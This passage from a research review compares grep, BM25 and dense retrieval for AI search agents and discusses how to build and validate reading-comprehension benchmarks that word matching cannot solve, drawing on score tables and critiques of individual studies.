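| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1 | 83.6 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7 | 75.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 89.7 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 81.9 | 75.0 | 78.5 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 86.2 | 62.9 | 89.2 | 83.6 |

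In the second experiment, vector search beat grep in five of the nine pairs with complete results. Opus 4.6's grep score in Claude Code differed by 17 points between the two experiments, more than most of the differences between grep and vector search. So these tests don't establish that grep is better, but they do show that a capable model can often find what it needs with exact strings, at least in chat histories, where the answer is often a literal date, number or preference.

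### When exact matching fails

Salemi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to search 21 million Wikipedia passages with grep-like commands. Their agent, GrepSeek, scored highest on five of eight question sets, including BrowseComp-Plus, where it reached 34.2%. Its average score was 5.7% higher, in relative terms, than the best dense-retriever agent's.

GrepSeek's training resembles ActiveQA's, because the reward is again the F1 score of the final answer, or zero if the output breaks the required format. But GrepSeek's commands stayed readable. Before reinforcement learning, Salemi and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 worked examples of sensible searches. Without this step, training collapsed, and the best average score was 0.32 instead of 0.52. ActiveQA's rewriter had no search examples to learn from before its reward stage.

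Exact matching works very well for rare strings. One question asks which component of the explosive shellite has a certain chemical formula. GrepSeek searched for the formula and found picric acid, while the dense retriever returned passages about other chemicals.

Two of its failures show what grep lacks:

- One question asks who was US president when Citibank was founded. GrepSeek looked for passages containing "Citibank" and "founded". Grep returns matches in the order of the file, and the first was about a film company. The model then tried the year 1863, found a forerunner of the bank from that year and answered Abraham Lincoln. Citibank dates from 1812, so the answer is James Madison.
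- Another asks where the French politician Édouard Vaillant was born. A search for his name with the accent found nothing, and a search without it found only a page about a historian who had written a book on him. The model fell back on memory and answered Paris instead of Vierzon. The right passage does contain the accented name, so the cause was probably the way the file stores the letter.

Both failures were in selection, and in both the model filled the gap from memory. Ranking by relevance would have solved the Citibank case, where the dense retriever put the right page first. Accents and other variations in names probably contributed to GrepSeek's result on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. PopQA was the only set on which GrepSeek did significantly worse than the best agent with a dense retriever.

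### Larger collections and reworded questions

Unranked matches become a bigger problem as a collection grows. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a fictional company's documents. The researchers kept 500 questions and the relevant documents fixed, and added other documents in 28 steps, growing the collection from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. An agent with grep and file-reading tools did better on the smallest collections, but BM25 with one search and one language-model call overtook it at around 10 million tokens, or about 8,000 documents.

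To find out why, they ran three systems on the same 150 questions, with Qwen3.6-27B as the language model in all three. Scores are out of 100 and combine correctness with completeness.

| System | Score with 1,144 documents | Score with 511,959 documents | Model calls per question, largest collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One BM25 search, one answer | 81.3 | 54.8 | 1.0 |
| Agent with grep and file tools | 87.1 | 36.9 | 36.1 |
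| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 5.8 |

The grep tool returned at most 30 file names, unranked, so in a large collection the right file was often left out of the list. The agent found at least one relevant document for 39% of the questions, compared with 72% for a single BM25 search. When it did find one, it gave better answers than the single-search system. Giving the agent BM25 fixed the search and kept the advantage in reading. In the last row, the agent's first search was always the original question and returned the same five texts as the single-search system, so the rise from 54.8 to 69.4 came from further searching and reading.

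Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their questions favour word matching, because the questions contain precise terms and many of the misleading documents resemble the right ones in meaning. The benchmark's developers also generated questions from the documents themselves or with an agent exploring them, and BM25 has always done well on questions produced this way. To test the effect of wording, Wang and colleagues paraphrased about 150 questions. On the smallest collection, BM25 scored 63.9, the grep agent 73.3 and a dense retriever 51.8.

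So BM25 stayed ahead of the dense retriever, but this control is weaker than it looks. In other scoring sessions with the original wording, BM25 scored 81 to 82 on a 150-question sample and the grep agent scored 86 to 87. If the samples are the same, rewording lowered BM25's score by about 18 points and the agent's by about 13. The paraphrase test covered only two small collections, so it is unknown whether BM25 would keep its lead in half a million documents. The dense retriever was also small, with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the one in the BrowseComp-Plus tests.

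### Scoring the answer together with its evidence

A correct answer can come from the right document, from memory or from a guess. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, an October 2026 study that extended NoLiMa's tests of finding facts that share no words with the question, tries to separate these sources. The model must return its answer and the numbers of the lines that support it. One score counts correct answers, another counts correct citations, and a joint score counts only the questions where both are right. In one example, a line describes Stuart as vegan, and the question is which character can't eat Brandade, a fish dish. The answer "Stuart" earns the joint point only if the model also cites that line.

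Checking the retrieved texts, the answer and the citations separately helps locate a failure in a system that searches before it answers. If the needed lines are not in the retrieved texts, the search failed. If they are there but the answer is wrong, the reading failed. If the answer is right but the citations are wrong, the model may not have used the text.

The study applied this to MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions that each need two to four facts from different news articles. It split 609 articles into 6,296 chunks and ranked them with an OpenAI embedding model. The top ten chunks contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions and all of them for 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly with those ten chunks and 86% with full articles that always included the needed ones. The scores were 48% and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 44% and 78% for Gemini 3 Flash.

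The 60% is surprisingly high compared with the 19%. If the search did about as well on the tested questions as in general, GPT-5 answered at least 40% of the tested questions correctly without all the listed facts, which an answer score alone would not show. It may have guessed or remembered the answers, or some of the listed facts may not have been necessary.

The title's conclusion is stronger than these results support. The figures for the three models come from a pilot of 50 questions, so each question is worth two points. The search had to find facts among all 609 articles, while the models in the other condition received the right articles plus 20 others. The difference of 26 to 34 points therefore reflects both poor ranking and a much larger pool of articles.

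A second test, on questions about research papers, gave both conditions the same 11 papers. All five models still scored higher with the full text, but only by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 38 answerable questions. In a larger test with 200 questions and three open models, the full text also scored higher on both sets.

The retriever in these tests also searched only once, by similarity of meaning, whereas agents can search again for a missing fact. In Pi-Serini, the search had already found most of the evidence, but the model either didn't look at it or didn't use it. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is recognizing useful evidence, which is almost the opposite of the title's claim. The two findings are compatible, because one search for several facts at once is much harder than a dozen searches for one fact each. Nobody has yet applied the joint score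 to BrowseComp-Plus agents, although Pi-Serini already asks its models to cite documents.

Models also differ in how well they cite evidence. When a NoLiMa question had two supporting lines, GPT-5 cited each of them more than 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main one 64.6% of the time and the other 21.4%.

### Models newer than GPT-5.5

There seems to be no published result for a model newer than GPT-5.5 on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with BM25. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol attempting a single question with a fast version of grep. One search printed 3.2 million characters, more than the model could accept, and the run ended without an answer. A revised harness kept the same search tool but cut off long outputs and shortened the history when it grew too long. The model then ran 47 narrower searches without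 finding a candidate, kept notes on its clues, and eventually answered correctly.

OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives access to many companies' models, reported in August 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0% on the original BrowseComp. The agent searched the web through Perplexity, a commercial search engine, so the score doesn't show how well the agent would have done with word matching.

Larger versions of the test may be harder for BM25. Vuong and colleagues also used two of these, one with 232 questions and 6 million Wikipedia articles and one with 57 questions and 553 million documents. Their agent, which depends on neural retrievers, did better than two other open-source harnesses on both. Pi-Serini's 1,000 results per search cover 1% of the BrowseComp-Plus collection but only 0.0002% of the largest one. Hsu and colleagues tested it only on BrowseComp-Plus.

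## How should a comprehension test be built so that matching is not enough?

Partial-input baselines, decoys and shuffled text reveal faults in existing benchmarks. Anyone building a new benchmark first has to decide what a reader should get out of a text. Researchers disagree about this, and their answers lead to different tests.

### What a reader should get out of a text

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, argue that benchmark builders should pick a class of texts, write down what any reader of such a text should know afterwards, and only then write questions to cover it. They criticise most builders for starting instead with questions that seem hard, such as ones that need arithmetic or several steps of reasoning, and hoping that a system able to answer them will be useful. They compare this to training as a sprinter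 by copying whichever gym exercises look hardest.

There are two complaints about datasets like SearchQA. The first is that quiz writers don't ask about things everyone finds obvious, although a machine may get those wrong. The second is that the builders started with the question and then looked for text, so the question concerns only a small part of the text. A system can answer the Gandhi clue without understanding anything else in the fifty snippets.

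For stories, Dunietz and colleagues propose four groups of questions: where things and people are, what happens in what order, what causes each event, and why the characters act as they do. In their example, it is raining, and a dog called Rover runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain and runs back inside. They read "why did he run inside?" as "why did he run inside instead of staying put?" A full answer is that it is raining, that rain doesn't fall indoors, and that most dogs prefer to stay dry, but only the first of these facts is in the story.

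To test systems on such content, they wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two short stories from RACE, the collection of English exams from China. Many of the wrong options reuse words that stand near the question's words in the story, or differ from the right option by a small change. They also asked for each fact in at least two wordings, which made 98 groups of questions. They gave the test to two colleagues and to XLNet, a leading language model of the time, which scored about 82% on ordinary RACE questions. These are the scores in percent:

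| | XLNet | Guessing | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 37 | 15 | 96 |
| Groups with every wording right | 20 | 4 | 93 |

If XLNet's answers to two wordings of a question had been independent, it would have got both right about 14% of the time. It got both right 20% of the time, which is not much higher, so many of its correct answers probably came from luck or from cues in one wording. Two stories are a small sample, and XLNet dates from 2019, so the scores don't show how well current models would do. But any benchmark could add this check by asking for the same fact twice, which takes little extra work.

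The rest of the proposal takes a lot of labour, because trained annotators have to write out everything a reader should know about each story. In a trial on 12 stories, five annotators mostly agreed on the causes of events but organised their explanations differently. Dunietz and colleagues would prefer systems to answer in their own words, but people would then have to grade the answers. Multiple choice is easier to grade, but the options contain hints, and choosing among them is easier than the work a useful system would have to do.

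Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, take their account from the psychology of reading. According to an influential model in that field, a reader builds three representations of a text:

- The surface structure consists of the words and grammar of each sentence.
- The textbase consists of the statements that the text makes and the local links between them, such as who "she" refers to.
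- The situation model is a coherent picture of what is going on, which draws on the reader's background knowledge as well as the text.

Sugawara and colleagues give the example of a passage in which a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps, wanders off and goes into a forest. The question of who climbed out requires only the surface structure. The question of where she went after escaping ought to require the textbase, because the passage never uses the word "escape", but a system could simply return the last place the passage mentions. The question of what would have happened if the mother had been awake requires the situation model, because the reader has to imagine events that the passage doesn't describe. They conclude that most existing datasets hardly test the situation model.

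They also draw on psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities, and its idea of construct validity, which is the degree to which a score means what people take it to mean. It has six aspects:

1. Content: the test covers enough of the skills.
2. Substantive: people or systems that do well get there by the process that the test targets.
3. Structural: the scoring reflects the parts of the ability.
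4. Generalizability: the findings carry over to other datasets and systems.
5. External: the scores relate as expected to scores on other tasks.
6. Consequential: using the scores does no harm, for example by hiding bias or weakness to attack.

Sugawara and colleagues consider the substantive aspect the most important for reading tests. They find that most datasets fail it because a correct answer doesn't show how the system found it. In these terms, the relevance hypothesis is that SearchQA and similar benchmarks lack substantive validity.

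One of their proposed checks is to remove the feature that a question should test, for instance by replacing every pronoun with a meaningless word, and see whether people can still answer. If people can, the question doesn't test pronouns. Another approach is to alter the passage slightly so that the right answer changes. They are more doubtful about filtering out questions that a model can answer from biases in the data, because the same fact can be a bias in one test and relevant knowledge in another. For example, it is common sense that dogs dislike rain, but a system could use this to explain Rover's behaviour without reading the story. Dunietz and colleagues want questions about obvious things, which are especially vulnerable to this. Both groups recommend fiction as part of the solution, since a system can't have learned the events of a new story beforehand.

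In *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) postulate that a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. They regard this ability as sufficient for understanding but not necessary, and they don't try to describe what goes on in a reader. They consider questions a good format because no formal notation captures everything a paragraph means.

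Requiring a system to answer arbitrary questions about a text is a high standard, because a dataset with one or a few questions per text can't establish that the system would answer any others. Gardner and colleagues also restrict reading comprehension to a single coherent passage and treat finding the right paragraph as a separate ability, so SearchQA's fifty snippets from different pages would not qualify. Part of the disagreement over the relevance hypothesis is therefore about which tasks count as reading comprehension.

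Gardner and colleagues warn that questions easily leak cues to the answer, mostly because there are so few possible answers. A system that picks a span from a paragraph in effect chooses among a hundred or so options, and far fewer once it has ruled out spans of the wrong type. Free-form answers would remove most of these cues, but in 2019 nobody had a reliable automatic way to grade them. Language models now grade such answers in benchmarks like BrowseComp-Plus, so grading is less of an obstacle.

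### Publishing what matching alone can do

The easiest remedy is to run BM25 on the finished benchmark and publish how often it ranks a correct text first. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, it did so for 22.7% of QASPER's questions about research papers and 36.3% of the machine-written Wikipedia questions.

The Wikipedia figure was measured after strict filtering. The researchers rejected any question that shared a run of four words with its source text or scored above 0.35 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, and they applied the same test to the paraphrased questions. The filter removed only 16% of the questions, leaving 1,945 of 2,306. The researchers also balanced the types of question, which reduced the final set to 951. BM25 still ranked the right text first for more than a third of the questions, probably because it needs only a few rare words in common.

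A BM25 figure can be low because the pool of texts is large or the questions are vague, not only because the questions require understanding. Each QASPER question concerns one paper, but the retrievers had to search more than 1,500, and a question such as "Which baselines do they compare with?" would fit most of them. A dense retriever also did much worse on QASPER than on the Wikipedia set, scoring 0.125 against 0.413 on a scale from 0 to 1 for placing the evidence near the top of the first ten results. The BM25 figure is therefore most useful alongside figures for a strong retriever and for people. If all three are low, the questions are probably at fault.

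For SearchQA, it would be useful to know how often BM25 picks a snippet containing the answer from a clue's own fifty snippets. Nobody seems to have published that figure. The nearest is BM25's 35.9% in MultiReQA, where the pool held sentences from all the clues.

### Measuring overlap

A builder can also measure the overlap between questions and texts without running a search. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (Hadar, Shubi and colleagues, 2025) does this for OneStopQA, a set of 486 multiple-choice questions on 162 paragraphs from the *Guardian*. On average, 46% of a question's words occur in its paragraph, compared with 53% for SQuAD. If only content words count, the figures are 38% and 49%. The comparison is fair because the two datasets have questions and paragraphs of similar length. Figures from different studies are harder to compare. Guo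 and colleagues, for example, used a different program in MultiReQA and measured 56.4% for SQuAD.

Word matching would be a good guide to where to look in a OneStopQA paragraph. People marked the critical span of each paragraph, the part a reader needs to answer the question. The critical span averages only 32 words and the rest of the paragraph about 77, but the question shares 28.5% of its content words with the critical span and 15.3% with the rest. Hadar and colleagues count all words, find shares of about 34% and 28%, and conclude that the relevant text doesn't stand out much. But longer texts share more words by chance, so the difference in length narrows that gap.

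OneStopQA's answers are its better protection against matching. *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) explains that the critical span does not contain the right answer word for word. One of the wrong options is a plausible misreading of the same span. *STARC* (2020), which introduced the method, describes these misreadings as a guarantee that finding the span is not enough. In SearchQA, by contrast, finding the right few words is enough to answer the question. Writing questions like OneStopQA's takes careful manual work on each one, which helps explain why OneStopQA has 486 questions and SearchQA has 140,461.

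### Changing how people write the questions

Questions often share words with a text because the question writer was looking at it. To avoid this, NewsQA gave crowdworkers only a bullet-point summary of each news article, while the system has to answer from the article itself. NarrativeQA does the same with film scripts. The sentence most similar to the question contains the answer much less often in NewsQA than in SQuAD, though this is partly because NewsQA's texts are longer.

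Gardner and colleagues list TriviaQA as another example of this remedy, because its builders collected the questions before the texts. But BM25 does well on TriviaQA, so keeping writers away from the text is evidently not enough if they already know the answer. Questions from people who want to know something, such as the search queries in Natural Questions, avoid both problems because the people asking have neither seen the text nor know the answer. But few researchers have access to a search engine's logs, and many such questions have no answer in the text, so annotators have to check each one. Dunietz and colleagues also object that search users, like quiz writers, rarely ask about the obvious things that understanding depends on.

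Another technique is to write questions in pairs that differ by a word or two but have different answers. In ROPES, a dataset about causes and effects, a writer might turn "Which city would have more trees?" into "Which city would have fewer trees?" A system that only matches words will tend to give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The method works only for questions where a small edit changes the answer.

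While writing questions for DROP and Quoref, crowdworkers could see whether a model trained on SQuAD answered them correctly, and they learned to write questions that it got wrong. DROP tests arithmetic and counting over a passage, and Quoref tests whether a model can track who or what a passage refers to. Gardner and colleagues recommend this method but warn that writers may adjust the wording until the model fails, which makes the question awkward rather than deep. The dataset also comes to depend on the weaknesses of one particular model.

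### Questions that need the whole text

All these remedies still allow questions whose answer is in one place, where a good ranker can find it. Questions about a whole collection of texts avoid this because no single passage contains the answer. *Beyond Facts* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind MultiReQA) introduces Text2DistBench, which is built around such questions. A model gets 50 YouTube comments about a film or song, along with basic facts such as the cast and a summary. It then has to estimate, for example, what share of the comments are about the acting, or say whether those comments are mostly positive.

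Three language models labeled every comment by topic and as positive or negative, and Guo and colleagues used the majority label. They dropped comments that had no majority label or that covered several topics. Human annotators confirmed 95% of the remaining labels. The correct answers come from counting the labels. The test's 540 questions cover 20 films and songs released between July and October 2025, after the tested models' training data ended. The process is automatic, so the researchers can replace the films and songs as newer models appear.

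When the model estimates percentages, its score is

1 − ½ × Σ |p̂ − p|

where p is the true share of each category, p̂ is the model's estimate, and the sum runs over all categories. If the true shares of four topics are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% and the model answers 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, the differences add up to 0.2 and the score is 0.9. In the other two tasks, the model names the most common or second most common category, and its score is the share of correct answers. The last column of the table is for questions that combine topic and opinion, such as whether praise for the actors is the second most common type of comment.

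| Model | Estimating shares | Most common | Second most common | Second most common, topic and opinion combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.881 | 0.839 | 0.732 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.859 | 0.804 | 0.760 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.689 | 0.673 | 0.406 | 0.167 |
| Guessing | 0.577 | 0.314 | 0.315 | 0.125 |

An answer that gives every category the same share scores 0.577, so the estimates are less impressive than they look. The naming tasks separate models better, but the scores in the last column are based on very few questions. They are all multiples of one-eighteenth, which suggests 18 questions rather than the 20 that Guo and colleagues describe. With 18 questions, the gap between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is two questions.

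Relevance ranking can't answer such questions, but shallow methods might. In a partial-input baseline, Guo and colleagues gave the models only the basic facts about each film or song. The models did better than guessing, perhaps because opinions about new releases follow a common pattern, and better still when given the comments. A program that counts words such as "lyrics" or "voice" in each comment would be a more demanding comparison. Guo and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the test can be solved by counting keywords rather than reading.

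### The same verb in two situations

*FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) tests single sentences in which the shared words don't help. "He left the bank after talking with a friend" describes someone walking out of a building, while "He left the bank at the age of sixty" describes someone quitting a job, although the sentence doesn't mention a job. Linguists use the term "frame" for the background situation that a word brings to mind.

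Each question describes one situation, such as a person quitting a job, and comes with two sentences that use the same verb. The model has to say which of them fits, with "both" and "neither" as further options. GPT-5 wrote the English sentences from the entries in FrameNet, a hand-made dictionary of frames, with instructions to make one pair for each question as similar as possible in wording. Three native speakers checked them, and Yano and Sasano kept the 599 questions that at least two of the three had answered correctly and found acceptable. These are accuracies in percent on the English version:

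| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 98.6 |
| Native speakers | 96.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, with reasoning | 80.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, without reasoning | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, with reasoning | 33.3 |

Several large models scored higher than the native speakers. The speakers' score is probably too high, because their answers decided which questions were kept. GPT-5 had written the questions it answered, which might have given it an advantage, so Yano and Sasano had Gemini 3.1 Pro write another 100. The pattern of results was similar.

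Shared wording made the questions slightly harder. Almost every model in the detailed analysis did between 0.6 and 4 points worse on the pairs written to be similar. Some of the remaining errors may come from debatable answer keys. One question asks which sentences describe a ceremonial rite. In one sentence, a couple christen their boat the *Sea Breeze* at the pier, and in the other they christen it with a bottle of champagne. Only the second counts as correct, but the largest Qwen and Gemma models in the analysis chose both, as many people probably would.

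FrameBench tests something BM25 can't do, and it separates small models from large ones. But its questions are too easy to show differences among the best models of 2026, and it covers only the meaning of a verb in a single sentence. A model that scores 99% on FrameBench may still lose track of a fact in a long text, as models of similar ability did on NoLiMa.

### Can a flawed benchmark still compare systems?

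These remedies cost money and produce smaller datasets, so a builder could reasonably ask whether they are necessary. Researchers mostly use benchmarks to find out which method is better, and a benchmark that rewards matching might be good enough for that. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, provide strong evidence for this view. They trained and tested 20 methods published between 2016 and 2020, from BiDAF to BERT and its successors, separately on each of 32 benchmarks. They compared the benchmarks' rankings of the methods using Kendall's τ, as Štefánik and colleagues did, and counted anything above 0.8 as high agreement.

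| Benchmark | τ with the SQuAD ranking | What its questions are like |
|---|---|---|
| QAMR | 0.94 | Simple questions about who did what |
| HotpotQA | 0.92 | Combine facts from several articles |
| NewsQA | 0.87 | Writers saw only a summary |
| Natural Questions | 0.84 | Real search queries |
| DROP | 0.77 | Counting and arithmetic |
| Children's Book Test, names | 0.88 | Missing word in a story |
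| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 0.85 | Missing word in a story |

A τ of 0.94 means that the two rankings agree on 97% of pairs of methods, and a τ of 0.77 means that they agree on about 88%. The Children's Book Test ranks methods much as SQuAD does, even though systems can answer about half of its questions without the story. The benchmarks that Liu and colleagues describe do not include SearchQA.

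They then tried texts with no meaning. Each passage in FuzzySyntheticQA is 150 words drawn at random from a vocabulary list. A question consists of up to ten words from around the answer, with the answer blanked out. A program replaces some of the words with similar ones, shuffles them slightly and drops about a fifth of them. A system can find the answer only by looking for the place where the words roughly match. Methods without pre-training on large amounts of text ranked in much the same order on this test as on SQuAD.

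This is some of the best evidence for the relevance hypothesis as it stood in 2017 and early 2018, when readers such as BiDAF did not yet have such pre-training. Differences between those readers on SQuAD looked much like differences in how well they matched words approximately. The agreement did not hold for BERT and later models, whose pre-training raised their scores on SQuAD but not on FuzzySyntheticQA. Replacing the random words with real Wikipedia passages didn't restore the agreement (τ = −0.19).

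Results on a second artificial benchmark, WikidataSyntheticQA, agreed with those on SQuAD for both groups of methods. Its passages are lists of database facts, such as "Mae Jemison worked for NASA", without normal prose. The questions use alternative names for the same things, reverse relations (from "employer" to "employee") or replace a name with its category (from "NASA" to "space agency"). When Liu and colleagues removed the alternative names, every method scored almost perfectly. So the ability that separated these methods, on SQuAD as well, seems to include recognizing when different expressions mean the same thing, which takes more than counting shared words.

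Benchmarks do not always rank methods the same way. On bAbI's machine-written tasks, methods scored either near 100% or near chance, so the rankings had little in common with SQuAD's. Using a system to filter out questions can also distort the rankings. ReCoRD, a set of news questions, excludes every question that a strong reading system called SAN could answer. Its rankings agreed with SQuAD's for methods better than SAN but not for weaker ones.

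The defence does cover choosing between methods, even with a much smaller training set. Cutting SQuAD's training set from about 88,000 questions to 20,000 barely changed the ranking of methods (τ = 0.94 with the full version). But τ compares only the order of the methods, and the size of the gaps between them can mislead. BERT's lead over ReasoNet, for example, was about four times as large on the hardest decoys as on ordinary SQuAD questions. The result also applies only to methods that researchers train afresh on each benchmark. A system trained only on SQuAD often does badly on other benchmarks, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

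The defence does not cover claims that a system understands what it reads. A test built on passages of random words, which contain nothing to understand, still ranked the older methods much as SQuAD did, so agreement between rankings can't be evidence that either benchmark measures understanding. Among the aspects of validity that Sugawara and colleagues list, agreement supports generalizability but leaves the substantive aspect open. To make a claim about understanding, a builder needs evidence of how systems reach their answers, for example from paired questions with opposite answers or from a score that also requires systems to identify the right supporting lines.
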